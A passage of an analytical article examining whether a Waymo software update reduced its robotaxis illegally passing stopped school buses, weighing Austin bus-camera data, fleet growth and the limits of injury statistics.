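Even if a clear majority of the incidents came after the update, that would not show that the problem got worse. The period after the update lasted almost a year, and Waymo expanded during it, for example into Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, so the rate per stopped bus could still have fallen. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how many stopped buses each car had encountered, but there is no public figure.

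Austin offers the best public evidence of a trend because every school bus there has cameras. A city without bus cameras could appear to have no violations. Austin recorded six cases in the eight weeks after the update. Excluding about three weeks of holidays, that is a little over one per school week, compared with 1.5 before the update. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

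Austin appears to have had no new cases between mid-January and early March, because the 25 tickets it had issued by early March match the number of cases up to 14 January. At the old rate, the district would have recorded about ten more in those seven weeks, and it would almost never have recorded zero by chance. If Waymo's statement about citations is correct, there were also no citations in roughly 20 school weeks between late March and early November, when the old rate would have produced about 30.

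The November update did not stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses, but violations probably became much rarer in Austin about two months later. Further changes to the software or to remote assistance are more likely than the update to explain the drop. Waymo could also have reduced violations by sending fewer cars past bus stops, but that reduction would not last if it later sent them back.

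A low rate may still produce many incidents as Waymo grows. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the query covers nearly three-quarters of Waymo's cars, which implies a fleet of about 3,900. Claims Journal mentions reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000. If each car kept illegally passing school buses at the same rate, there would be about five times as many violations.

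### Why the injury record doesn't settle it

When Austin parents objected, Waymo answered that its cars had one-twelfth as many crashes that injured pedestrians as human drivers would have. If Waymo's own comparison is right, it is a good reason to want more of these cars on the road, and it strengthens the case against a long halt.

Waymo's injury record can't show whether its cars stop for school buses. The company reported no collisions from the fault that led to its recall, so those violations add nothing to its injury figures. Deaths are also too rare to reveal the problem. According to NHTSA figures quoted by Fox 7 Austin, other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses in the United States between 2014 and 2023. A fleet of a few thousand cars could pass buses illegally for years without killing anyone, and the violations wouldn't affect its injury record unless a car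 hit someone.
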